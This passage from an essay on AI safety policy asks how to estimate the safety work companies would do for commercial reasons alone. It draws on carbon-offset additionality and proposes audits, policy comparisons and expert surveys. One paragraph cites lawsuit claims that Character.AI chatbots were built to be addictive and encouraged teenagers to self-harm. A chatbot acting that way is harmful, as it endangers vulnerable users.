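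The commercial default also depends on when it begins. Companies now use RLHF because it is profitable, so a default that begins in 2026 includes it, but in one that begins in 2015 it may not appear for years. As safety research becomes ordinary practice, the default gets safer and the research seems to have contributed less. A forecaster can avoid this by stating the date on which non-commercial work stops and assuming that everything learned by then remains available.

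Carbon offsets show what happens when money depends on the baseline. The buyer of an offset pays someone else to reduce emissions, for example by leaving a forest standing, and counts the reduction as her own. The reduction is "additional" only if it wouldn't have happened without the payment. In 2023, Thales West and colleagues compared 26 forest projects in six countries with similar areas that had no project, and reported in *Science* that most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation.

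The seller of a carbon offset profits from claiming that loggers were about to cut down the forest. People in AI can have similar motives. A research group that wants a grant benefits if donors believe companies would do no safety work without the group, and a company that opposes regulation benefits if politicians believe it would take every precaution without being required to. Neither the group nor the company should be the only source for the baseline.

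Forest carbon offsets can also fail because loggers move to the next forest. Likewise, if one AI company agrees to slow down, its customers and researchers may move to a competitor. Forest scientists can at least look for similar land without an offset project, but nobody can compare our AI industry with one that never had a safety community.

### Estimating the commercial default

Smaller comparisons are still possible, and companies' publications are an obvious starting point. However, Strauss and colleagues warn that commercial incentives may discourage companies from thoroughly studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or attract regulators. They also find that when companies occasionally disclose risks, they focus on malicious users and neglect the harm that profitable uses can cause.

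Lawsuits show some of what this leaves out. Strauss and colleagues cite claims that Character.AI designed its chatbots to be addictive and that some encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Such cases can show where commercial incentives produced too little care, but only for harms with an identifiable victim who can sue.

Internal budgets would be more useful. An auditor could ask a company to list its work on control and give the main reason for each project, such as a customer contract, a legal duty, the risk of a lawsuit or staff concern. The reasons would overlap and managers might give flattering answers, so the auditor could check them against what the company cut when money or computing power was short. A project that survived only because a law required it doesn't belong in a commercial default that leaves out that law.

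Policy changes can provide better evidence. When a law applies only to companies above a certain size, researchers could compare companies just above and just below the threshold, before and after the law takes effect. They could also study what happens when a programme ends. For example, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for long-term AI risk. Researchers could check whether anyone resumed each of the team's projects, how long that took, and whether the new work was public. If staff continued the same projects at another company, the loss to the world would be smaller than the loss to OpenAI.

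For new methods, researchers could measure the delay between a safety group's first demonstration and the first independent version by a company with no ties to that group. This would give a rough estimate of how much sooner the method arrived because of the safety group. The comparison wouldn't work well for RLHF, because so many of the people who developed it commercially had worked with those who developed it for safety.

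All this evidence comes from systems that haven't caused a catastrophe. Companies might become more careful as the danger grows, or the harm to outsiders might grow much faster than the companies' own losses, as in the earlier model of external harm. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the amount of safety work will therefore still take judgment, which surveys could collect more carefully.

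A survey could ask each expert for the probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 on the present course. It could then ask for the same probability assuming that, from January 2027, companies do only the safety work that serves their owners' financial interest, with ordinary liability law still in force and no laws written for AI. The second question should say whether capability may grow faster or slower as a result. Half the experts could be told that it may, and the other half that capability stays on its present course. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much of the credit for reducing risk depends on that assumption.
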